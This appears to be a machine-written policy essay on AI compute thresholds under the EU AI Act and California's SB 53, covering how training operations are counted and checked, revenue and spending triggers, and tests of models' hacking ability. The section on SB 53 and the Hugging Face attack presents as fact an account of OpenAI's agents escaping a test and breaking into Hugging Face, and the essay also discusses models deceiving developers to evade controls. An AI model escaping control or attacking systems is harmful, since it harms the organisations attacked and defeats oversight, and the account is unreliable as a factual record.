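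The word "utilisation" can mislead. The Commission asks for the chips' average percentage of utilisation without defining it. The standard monitoring software for Nvidia's chips has a reading with nearly the same name, which shows the share of time the chip was doing any work. That reading can be close to 100 per cent while the chip performs a third of the operations it could at its peak. A lawyer comparing two sets of records might not know the difference between the two measures, though an engineer would.

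### What the Commission and California count

California defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* (2026). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the count is cumulative, so later training adds to the total. The statute sets no error margin and lists no exclusions.

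Recital 111 of the EU AI Act counts the computation used in activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pre-training (the main run on general data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission added much of the remaining detail in its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

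| Question | Commission guidelines, for the 10^25 line | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer | Count | Count |
| Generating training data that stays private | Count, including discarded samples | No rule |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | Leave out | No rule |
| Safety tests, exploratory research, failed data experiments | Leave out | No rule |
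| Training a larger model that then teaches this one (distillation) | Leave out | No rule |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | Leave out | No rule |
| Recalculating results to save memory | Leave out | No rule |
| Merging in another model's weights | Count the compute behind those weights | No specific rule |
| Number precision | Every floating-point operation counts equally | Integer and floating-point operations both count; no rule on precision |
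| Method and permitted error | Any method, accurate within 30 per cent in the developer's best judgement | No rule |

It is unclear whether the Commission revised these rules in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but describes the same 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models. In May 2026, the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed only the July 2025 text. That text came out on 18 July, so the law firm may have got the year wrong in its July date.

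TikTok objected that the Commission had put its method for counting users in the wrong kind of document. That objection would be weaker here, because the Commission lets developers choose how to count computation. A court could still disagree with one of the exclusions.

### Fine-tuning and generated data

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only pre-training. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to a model's compute, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so regulators would have to keep remeasuring its compute. Scaling laws, the known statistical relationships between compute and performance, concerned pre-training alone.

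American and European legislators counted training done after pre-training, and developers' practices have since made that look sensible. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A count that left out reinforcement learning would have missed about half of the model's training compute.

Reinforcement learning also makes the count harder. The model produces many attempts at a task so the developer can reward the good ones, and each attempt takes computation even if the developer discards it. Synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model generates for training, raises the same problem. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100.

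Counting the computation used to generate training data can make the total much larger. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes about six. If a developer generates 100 samples of equal length and trains on ten of them, generation takes 200 units of computation and training takes 60. The total is more than four times the computation used for training alone.

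In the earlier example, suppose the chips reached 30 per cent of their peak, and the developer then did further training that used a tenth as much computation as the main run. If the developer generated and discarded data in the Commission's proportions, the model's total is 1.03 × 10^26 with data generation counted. Without data generation, the later training falls to 2.2 × 10^24 and the total to 9.5 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. California's statute mentions reinforcement learning, so a judge would probably count the attempts the model generated during that process. It is less clear whether a judge would count data that an earlier model had generated months before.

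The European Commission's guidelines let a developer leave out the compute used to train a separate scoring model, but they have no specific rule for the compute used to run that model on millions of attempts. If the scores improve the main model, the developer should probably count that compute, because the Commission's general rule is to include everything that contributes to capability.

It is also unclear whether computation used after a model's release counts. Recital 111 covers work done before deployment, but the Commission tells developers to monitor their compute throughout the model's life. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and uses another 2 × 10^24 to improve it over the next year. The total exceeds the 10^25 threshold, but the developer could cite the recital to argue that the later work doesn't count.

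The Commission also uses a narrower count for its 10^23 threshold, covering only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. A developer can therefore have two correct totals for the same model, one for each threshold.

### Abandoned runs and number precision

Training on tens of thousands of chips breaks down regularly. After a fault, engineers go back to the last saved copy of the weights and repeat the lost work. Sometimes they abandon a run because the model has stopped improving.

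Suppose the developer later discarded eight of the 90 days of work in the run at 35 per cent of peak. The chips performed 1.09 × 10^26 operations, but only 9.9 × 10^25 of them contributed to the final weights, just under the 10^26 threshold. The Commission excludes research that helps only through what people learn from it, so a completely abandoned run seems to fall outside the count. A developer that used the abandoned weights as the starting point for a new model would have to include the run. The guidelines do not mention work repeated after a fault. California counts the original training run, which a judge could interpret as all the computation done during the run or only the part that contributed to the final weights.

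Precision matters mainly for the hardware method. Computers can store a number in 16 bits or, less exactly, in 8, and a modern AI chip does roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second. The Commission counts both kinds equally, so a developer cannot count an 8-bit operation as half an operation. The developer must also use the chip's peak speed for the precision it trained in. If it trained in 8 bits but used the 16-bit peak in the formula, it would report about half the true total. A developer that counts from the model's design avoids this problem, because the number of multiplications is the same at either precision.

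The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, while the state laws include integer ones. Developers train mostly in floating-point formats, so the difference matters little today. But a company that found a way to train with integers could argue that the European threshold did not apply to it.

These disputes would all be about what legislators meant to count, which is not a contested technical judgement. Once someone specifies what to include, two competent engineers with the same records should get similar totals. A person with the authority to decide could settle what to include for every developer at once. The Commission has tried to do this for most of the questions. Nobody has done so in California, so a judge there might have to choose a definition for the first time in a case where the choice determines who wins.

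Under the Commission's 30 per cent margin, a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations could have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25 and still have estimated within the rules. The Act's presumption depends on the true total, and the guidelines do not explain whether an honest estimate would protect the developer from a fine for failing to notify. Developers also have to make a first estimate before the main run begins, when they can only predict how well the chips will perform. The Commission expects them to document their assumptions and keep tracking the total, so it should at least be possible to tell later whether the estimate was honest.

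### Building on another company's model

Companies often start from a model someone else trained, especially when its developer has published the weights. The Commission treats a company that significantly changes another's model as the provider of a new one. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The test is relative because running the same data through a larger model takes more operations.

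Suppose the original model was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. A company that fine-tunes it with more than a third of that, 2 × 10^25, becomes a provider, and since the original model was already in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the new one is too. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which in this example is a sixth of the limit it would otherwise have. Modifiers therefore have a reason to ask for the figure, though the original developer may refuse to share it.

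The rule can also leave nobody responsible. For example, one company might train a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, which is under the European line, and another might add 2.5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^25, which is over it. The second company does not meet the test for becoming a provider because it added less than a third of the original computation, and the first company did not do the extra training. The same could happen if several companies each added a quarter in turn, because the guidelines do not specify whether to add successive modifications together.

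The European Commission describes the one-third test as indicative and thinks few modifications currently meet it. Its *General FAQ* stresses that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. Officials could therefore apply the rules to a company below a third if its work had greatly changed the model's capabilities, but this would require the sort of judgement that the fraction was meant to avoid. Identifying the modifier can also take some judgement. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's online service, for example, the Commission looks at factors such as who controls the weights.

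California sets no such fraction. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to train a model past the threshold. If a start-up takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25, the cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^26, but the start-up used less than a fifth of that itself. A judge could read the statute as covering the start-up, because the count includes the original run, or as excluding it, because someone else paid for and carried out most of the training.

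According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that figure, the bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have treated it as a "derivative" of the original. With that cut-off, a court would not have had to decide how much fine-tuning makes a model new.

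### Who checks the number

Regulators currently rely mostly on figures that developers report themselves. In the EU, a developer that expects to cross 10^25 must send the Commission its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concluded that the arrangements in the EU, in the UK and under the revoked American executive order all relied on self-reported figures. None had an independent technical mechanism for checking those figures or could confirm that a company had disclosed all its relevant training runs. The UK has no compute threshold, so the finding matters mainly for the other two.

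Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. Those records would be good evidence of the number of chips and the length of a run, but they do not cover a developer that owns its data centres or splits its training among several providers. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing job, but they cannot by themselves distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring gives false alarms.

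In the earlier example, billing records and power bills could confirm that 40,000 chips ran for 90 days. But the model's legal position depends on whether the chips reached 30 or 35 per cent of their peak, and only the developer's own logs are likely to show that.

Meters inside AI chips could directly measure the computation used in training. Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and people can access them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them a weak defence against a determined cheat. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and another four years to deploy enough of them.

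These limits matter more for a treaty between rival states, which may have no access to each other's records, than for a regulator that can demand documents. Tax authorities also start from self-reported figures, but they can audit the taxpayer, punish false returns and compare the return with reports from employers and banks. The European Commission has the first two powers in some form. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can require a developer to produce documents and fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The first formal requests, on 29 August 2026, covered safety and security in one group and copyright and training data in another, and neither group concerned checking compute.

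According to the European Commission, even providers of models below the systemic-risk line must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and energy consumption, and hand it over on request. The Commission can therefore ask for records from a developer that claims to have used 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Open-source models below the line are generally exempt, which leaves a gap.

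California's attorney general is in a weaker position. A company under 10^26 has no duties under the statute, so the state would have to use its general powers of investigation to find out whether the company had miscounted. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but only of large developers above the threshold, so a company that reports a total below it will not be audited.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute use.

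### How many models are close to a line

Nobody seems to have published a count of models near 10^25 or 10^26. The best figures are for the lower European line at 10^23. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson called that criterion fairly straightforward. It also reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had found at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might be over it. Outsiders could not tell whether nearly two in five of the 327 crossed the line. Much of that doubt probably arose because companies had published too little about their training, and most of them could work out the answer from their own records.

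The European Commission has also changed this threshold before. Its consultation draft suggested 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows. The Commission raised it tenfold after deciding that some of its example models, which universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover. A tenfold change affects far more models than any argument over how to count computation.

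Suppose, as a rough approximation, that models trained with between 10^25 and 10^27 operations are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many below the 10^26 threshold as above it. If estimates could be wrong by 30 per cent in either direction, any model with a reported total between 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26 could be on either side of the threshold. About 13 per cent of the models would fall in that range. If uncertainty over what to count could double or halve the totals, the share would be about 30 per cent.

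The true share could be higher or lower. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, the leading developers' models will pass through the narrower range in about five months. Smaller companies will keep reaching that range after them, and some may deliberately stop just short of the line. In Europe, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that people expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. Each of those models has to cross the doubtful range around that line.

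Most close cases would have modest consequences in California. The biggest companies already have models well over 10^26, so they must publish a safety framework whatever their next model's total. For them, a close count would decide only whether the new model needs a transparency report, and a company in doubt can publish one anyway. The count matters more for a company with revenue above $500 million whose largest model is near the threshold, because it would decide whether the company needs a framework at all. Close counts matter more often in Europe, where each model over 10^25 brings its own duties.

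## Whether the count still picks out the right models, and who changes it

A state could count every operation in a training run correctly and still apply its law to the wrong models. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, posted that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, most of a leading developer's 2026 models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. New York and Illinois use the same threshold, so their laws will have the same gap when they take effect in January.

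McCandlish gave no totals and did not explain how he counted, and including generated training data can make a count several times larger. "Most" also leaves room for a few much bigger models. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 operations and guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 is among them. This is an outsider's estimate, but it is compatible with McCandlish's statement, since a company can train one very large model and also release several smaller ones that cost less to run.

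Anthropic had said something similar before. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, as saying that the company contacted him in early 2025 about Claude Sonnet 3.7. It told him that the model would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for a new Claude model that used 8 × 10^25 operations, however capable the model was, even if the law still covered the company because of its largest models. Anthropic publishes test results for its models anyway, but California's law would allow another company to keep the results for such a model private.

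### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The reason was more likely the law's definition of a reportable incident than its compute threshold.

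The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises that definition, under which a loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The agents broke into computer systems, but no one is known to have been injured. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but the statute limits that term to dangers on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

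The attack came closest to another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls. The statute also requires the deception to show a materially greater catastrophic risk and to happen outside a test designed to bring it out. Experts could easily disagree about whether an escape from a cybersecurity test meets those conditions, and the developer judges first.

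The state's later proposals also suggest that SB 53 missed the July attack because its definition of an incident required an injury. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November that companies report any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, and that the deadline for most reports fall from 15 days to two. The first change would bring an attack like July's within the law. The state's announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), promises wider incident reporting but does not explain why SB 53 missed the attack.

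Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that the governor should have signed the earlier bill. SB 1047 also had a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it added a test of $100 million in training cost, so it would have done no better if the compute threshold had been the obstacle. But its broader definition of a safety incident would have required a company to report a model that acted on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe.

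The compute line may still have been a second obstacle. OpenAI doesn't publish its training totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models behind the agents were trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 covers only incidents that involve a frontier model, so if agents running on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations attacked a hospital and a patient died, the developer would have no duty under the law to report it. If legislators removed the injury condition but kept the compute line, the law could still miss the next attack. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

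### Why the same total means more each year

Developers keep getting better performance from the same amount of compute by improving model designs, data and training methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results from language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a likely range of five to 14 months.

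If that trend continued for three years after 2023, a developer could match an older 10^26 model with about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the European threshold. With the slower estimate of 14 months the figure is 1.7 × 10^25, and with the faster one of five months it is 6.8 × 10^23. The best available measurement therefore leaves a 25-fold range for the computation needed to match a model at a fixed threshold. It also comes from tests of how well models predict ordinary text, and nobody knows whether dangerous skills follow the same trend.

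Developers and users can also use more computation when they run a model, by having it work through a problem in thousands of intermediate steps or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model finds a working way to break into a computer system in 5 per cent of independent attempts. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. The training compute is the same whether someone runs the model once or 50 times. Repeated attempts help most when the attacker can see at once whether one succeeded, as with a break-in. They help less with advice on growing a pathogen, where each attempt could take weeks in a laboratory.

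*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) surveys such techniques along with others that developers apply after the main training run, such as giving a model tools. Most improved test scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase would have. Most cost under 1 per cent of what the original training cost.

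A developer can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, which gives it much of the larger model's skill with far less computation. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model toward the small model's total, and a developer using a competitor's model may not know how much compute its training took.

All three changes make models below the threshold more capable than legislators expected when they set it. Meanwhile, falling chip prices and bigger budgets push more models above it. The same threshold can therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models while covering a growing number of ordinary ones.

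### The reply that compute is only a filter

Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed threshold to be useful. She listed small models that had beaten much larger ones. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, and Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI researcher, have also criticised compute thresholds.

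Heim and Koessler proposed that regulators use compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. Regulators would then use other evidence to decide what the developer has to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, takes much the same position. So does Yo Shavit, who in 2023 proposed ways to verify large training runs from chip records. They defend the threshold because it spares small developers. Without some such filter, a university lab or a start-up might have to show that its model is harmless before releasing it.

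This answers the complaint that the threshold catches harmless models. If a weak model exceeds the threshold, the developer pays for some tests and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because it won't be examined at any later stage.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 20 are above the line and five are dangerous. If four of the dangerous models are above the line, the filter spares 980 models from scrutiny and misses one that needed it. A few years later, only two of the five might be above the line. The filter would then miss three dangerous models, but it would look as convenient as before because it would still spare almost as many models. The defenders' argument was sounder in 2024, when the most capable models were generally those trained with the most compute. If McCandlish's statement holds up, that link has weakened.

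The Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 is a partial remedy, but officials would have to establish what a model can do before designating it, which is the sort of judgement the count was meant to avoid.

Hooker suggested replacing the fixed number with a moving one, such as a percentile of the models released each year. This threshold would move without anyone having to estimate how fast algorithms improve. But a regulator would need compute totals for all the models, including those below the threshold, whose developers currently have no reason to report them. A company would also not know until the end of the year whether its model was covered, so a percentile does badly on California's criterion that developers should be able to tell before training.

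Hooker also wanted compute to be one item in an index of several risk factors. Governor Newsom's expert group proposed something similar in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The group found compute the most attractive cost-based threshold, but thought it best combined with other measures. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, those included a model's benchmark performance and its number of commercial users. An index would probably track danger more closely than compute alone. But someone would have to decide how many benchmark points are worth a tenfold change in compute, and specialists would disagree about that too.

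### Which way to move the line

Suppose a legislature set its line at 10^26 at the end of 2023 and asks two advisers to update it three years later.

The first adviser assumes the law targets a fixed level of danger. Developers can now reach that level with less compute, so she uses the eight-month estimate to lower the line to 4.4 × 10^24. The second adviser assumes the law targets the most advanced models of the day. He uses Heim and Koessler's figure of fourfold growth a year in the largest training runs, multiplies the old line by 64, and gets 6.4 × 10^27. The two new lines are more than a thousandfold apart, although both advisers accepted the same evidence.

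Most of this gap comes from a value choice about what the law is for, which a legislature can settle by stating the law's purpose. The rest depends on how fast algorithms improve, how much a model gains from computation at the time of use, and whether either trend will continue. Nobody can revise the threshold sensibly without making these contested technical judgements.

The AI Act's text reflects both pressures. Article 51 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of what might require the Commission to amend the threshold. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it if the target is a fixed capability. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford large training runs. The Act also measures models against the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. But if the Commission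 raised it to 10^26, and McCandlish's statement is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would lose the presumption that they pose systemic risk, and few people would say the new threshold described the state of the art better.

The Commission would make the change through a delegated act. After the three months allowed for objections, a developer could ask the EU's courts to annul the act for a manifest error, such as a failure to consider the effect of reinforcement learning. The act could therefore stand even if experts disagreed, but the Commission would have to explain in writing why it preferred one side.

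The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have given the attorney general a similar power to update the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly's analysis that month. Legislators later removed this power, which left only the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. For its first review, the department's public form, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, asks for comments on the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer.

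Because elected legislators make the decision, no company can challenge the new number by arguing that the department got the science wrong. The process is also slow. Wiblin notes that a law California passes in 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028, unless two-thirds of both houses vote for it as an urgent measure or the governor calls a special session. If the eight-month trend holds, developers will by then get nearly three times as much from each operation as when the department finished its review.

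Changing the threshold also matters to companies that currently fall below it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would put the framework and reporting duties of the state laws into federal law. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, recounts that the first analysis he saw accepted that the bill does not kill open-source AI, but still condemned it because the regulator could move the thresholds. Zvi rejects this objection because he thinks no bill can both promise never to restrict open models and deal with catastrophic risks. The objection is partly reasonable, because a threshold that only a legislature can move gives small developers more certainty than one that an agency can move, though it also goes out of date.

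One choice California still faces in implementing SB 53 is which companies such laws should cover, according to *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi, Scott Singer and 11 others. The statute already gives a numerical answer, so the remaining choice is mostly whether to keep it.

### The dispute over 10^25 in Washington

In October 2026 a draft federal safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. It sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws, and includes a power to halt models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has served as President Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the draft on 17 October in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces in part. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies,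 but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

A rough calculation suggests that a well-funded start-up can afford a training run of 10^25 operations but probably not one of 10^26. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second, and reaches 35 per cent of that in practice, does about 1.3 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a run of 10^25 takes about 8 million chip-hours. The Chinese company DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour when it published the cost of one of its models in 2024. At that price, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $16 million and a run of 10^26 about $160 million. If the cost of computation halves every two years, a run of 10^25 will cost about $4 million in four years.

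The same arithmetic helps Anthropic's side. If Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost about $30 million to train, it would have used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, above the draft's threshold and well below California's. That is a guess based on a vague figure, but it fits McCandlish's later statement. A federal law with a threshold of 10^26 operations might impose no model-specific duties on Anthropic for most of the models it released this year, or on any competitor that trains as efficiently.

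Both sides have an interest in the answer. Sacks has invested in many start-ups. Anthropic probably has at least one model above either threshold, so a lower threshold would affect it relatively little and would put duties on smaller rivals.

Sacks and Anthropic could agree on the compute total for every existing model and still disagree about where to set the threshold. They would need to predict how many companies will reach 10^25 operations and how soon, and judge how dangerous a model trained with that much compute is under current techniques. They would also have to weigh the burden on start-ups against the chance of missing a dangerous model. An auditor could not help with these judgements, though Congress could settle the threshold by a vote.

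Congress could also avoid part of the dispute by adding a revenue condition. If the draft applied its heavier duties only above both 10^25 operations and a high level of revenue, a start-up that spent $16 million on a training run would escape most of them. That would answer most of Sacks's objection without requiring anyone to decide which of the two compute figures is right.

### Counting money

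Legislators raised the revenue threshold in California's SB 53 from $100 million in an early version to $500 million, and also excluded developers of models below the compute threshold, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* concludes that the two thresholds together leave only a handful of companies covered by the law.

Revenue is easy to check, and SB 53 makes it hard to hide. The law counts affiliates' revenue, so a developer cannot get under the revenue threshold by moving its sales into a sister company. It also counts all revenue, so nobody has to decide which part came from AI.

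A revenue threshold can miss a company that is dangerous before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, raised $1 billion in 2024 and planned to sell no product until it had built an AI that surpasses people. Such a company would have no significant revenue, so SB 53 would not count it as a large developer even if it trained the biggest model in the world. The law also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose sales jumped from $100 million to $2 billion would not be covered until the following year.

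A threshold based on research spending covers companies like this. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued that the law should regulate large developers as companies, roughly as banks and insurers are regulated, and should choose them by a trigger such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. Ball was not working for a developer when they wrote it, but has since joined OpenAI, according to the list of contributors to *Trust but Verify*.

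They thought that compute was becoming a worse guide to a model's capability as developers relied more on computation when a model is used. They also pointed out that some dangers come from what a company does and have little to do with any particular model it sells, such as using an unreleased model internally, protecting its research badly against spies, or letting AI agents run with little supervision. The Hugging Face attack is a good example, because the agents escaped during a test. A duty on the company to report any loss of control would have applied whichever model the agents ran on and however much compute had gone into it.

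*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took the other side and considered thresholds based on the developer's characteristics generally undesirable. A large company may do little that is dangerous, and a small one may build a leading model. That objection is strong against a trigger such as the number of employees but weaker against spending on AI research, because a company can hardly reach the frontier without spending heavily. A spending threshold could still become outdated, as a compute threshold can. If the same performance costs less each year, a company may reach a dangerous level of capability with far less than $1 billion, especially by building on another company's published weights.

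Spending is also harder to count than revenue. When DeepSeek published a training cost of about $5.6 million in 2024, it said the figure left out earlier research and experiments, whose costs would count towards a research-spending trigger. An auditor would also have to decide how to treat chips that a company buys and uses for several years, or free computing time from an investor. Accounting rules cover most such problems but differ between countries. Under American rules, companies charge most research and development costs to the year they occur, while international rules allow some development costs to be spread over later years.

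The hardest part is separating AI research from everything else. A car company might spend $1 billion on self-driving software. A search company's engineers might work on a chatbot in the morning and on advertising in the afternoon, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to record those hours under advertising. California's November recommendations raise the same problem. Companies would have to report every quarter how they divide their computation, including the share used by AIs that do AI research, and the state could cap that share. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't avoid the cap by relabelling their work. Even with a good definition, the state would have to judge when the risk was high enough for a cap, which an auditor cannot settle.

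A financial threshold can also lose its advantage if its wording is vague. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists several signs of a large AI company. One is a valuation above $10 billion where AI makes up a "substantial portion" of the company's value or operations. Another is more than $500 million in yearly revenue from "AI-enabled products or services", a phrase that could describe almost any phone or online shop. The measure also includes a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which a commission could adjust.

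| Trigger | What an auditor can check | What stays disputable |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a fixed total | Token logs, chip-hours, cloud bills | Which operations count, and whether the total still tracks danger |
| Revenue above $500 million | The previous year's accounts, including those of affiliates | Whether a company with low sales is dangerous |
| AI research spending above $1 billion | Payroll, invoices, chip purchases | What counts as AI research, and how to spread the cost of chips |
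| A cap on the share of computation that AIs use for AI research | Records of jobs in the data centre | What counts as AI research, and how large a share is too risky |

These accounting disputes would hardly matter for the largest developers, which spend many times $1 billion on AI under any definition. A company just above the threshold would contest the accounting, but accountants could settle most of the dispute from its books, without anyone needing to know what its models can do.

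A law with a company-level trigger must still specify which models a covered company has to test. A large developer may release dozens in a year, from a small translation model to its most capable agent. The law could require tests of all of them, which would waste much of the testers' time, or it could return to a compute threshold to select which ones to test. Otherwise someone has to find out what each model can do.

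## Establishing what a model can do

If a law requires safeguards for any model that could attack a company's network without human help, someone has to design a test, run it and decide what the result means before an official can apply the law. Experts disagree about only some of the decisions involved in a capability finding, though critics of capability thresholds tend to assume that such a finding always requires contested technical judgement. Lawmakers can settle other decisions in advance, as California did when it wrote the blood-breath ratio into its drink-driving law.

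| Step | What someone has to decide | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm | Which danger the law is about, and how severe it must be | Mostly a value choice, which a legislature can make |
| Choose the tasks | What a model would have to do in a test to show that it could cause the harm | Contested technical judgement |
| Bring out the model's best performance | How many attempts and which tools to allow, and which version to test | Contested, unless a rule fixes the set-up |
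| Score the runs | What counts as a success | Mostly a convention, which a regulator can fix |
| Generalise to the world | Whether the result would hold for real targets and real users | Contested technical judgement |
| Compare with a line | Whether the result reaches the level in the law | Arithmetic if the line is a test score, often contested if it is a phrase or a forecast |

### Choosing tasks that represent the harm

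The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a model has to carry out a 32-step attack, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

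AISI's simulated network lacks much of what protects a real company, including security staff and defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, and could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. A realistic test would need some defenders, but specialists could argue at length about how many, and a developer fighting a regulator would presumably want more.

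Failures can be just as hard to interpret. AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, represents an attack on the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT sections and did not finish, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to protect a test's construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and its ecological validity, meaning that its conditions resemble real ones. Both are matters of degree, and no calculation shows when a test is valid enough to justify a fine.

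### Bringing out the best performance

AISI also has a set of shorter hacking tasks, each capped at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare results over time. It accepts that this limit understates what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. For The Last Ones, it allows 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

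It is therefore not obvious when testers have seen a model's best performance. A regulator could tell testers what to do by setting a token budget and a standard set of tools, but an attacker wouldn't have to keep to that budget, so the result might be a poor guide to the danger. In the earlier virology example, only a rule about effort could have made either the developer's 40 per cent or the enforcer's 65 per cent the official score.

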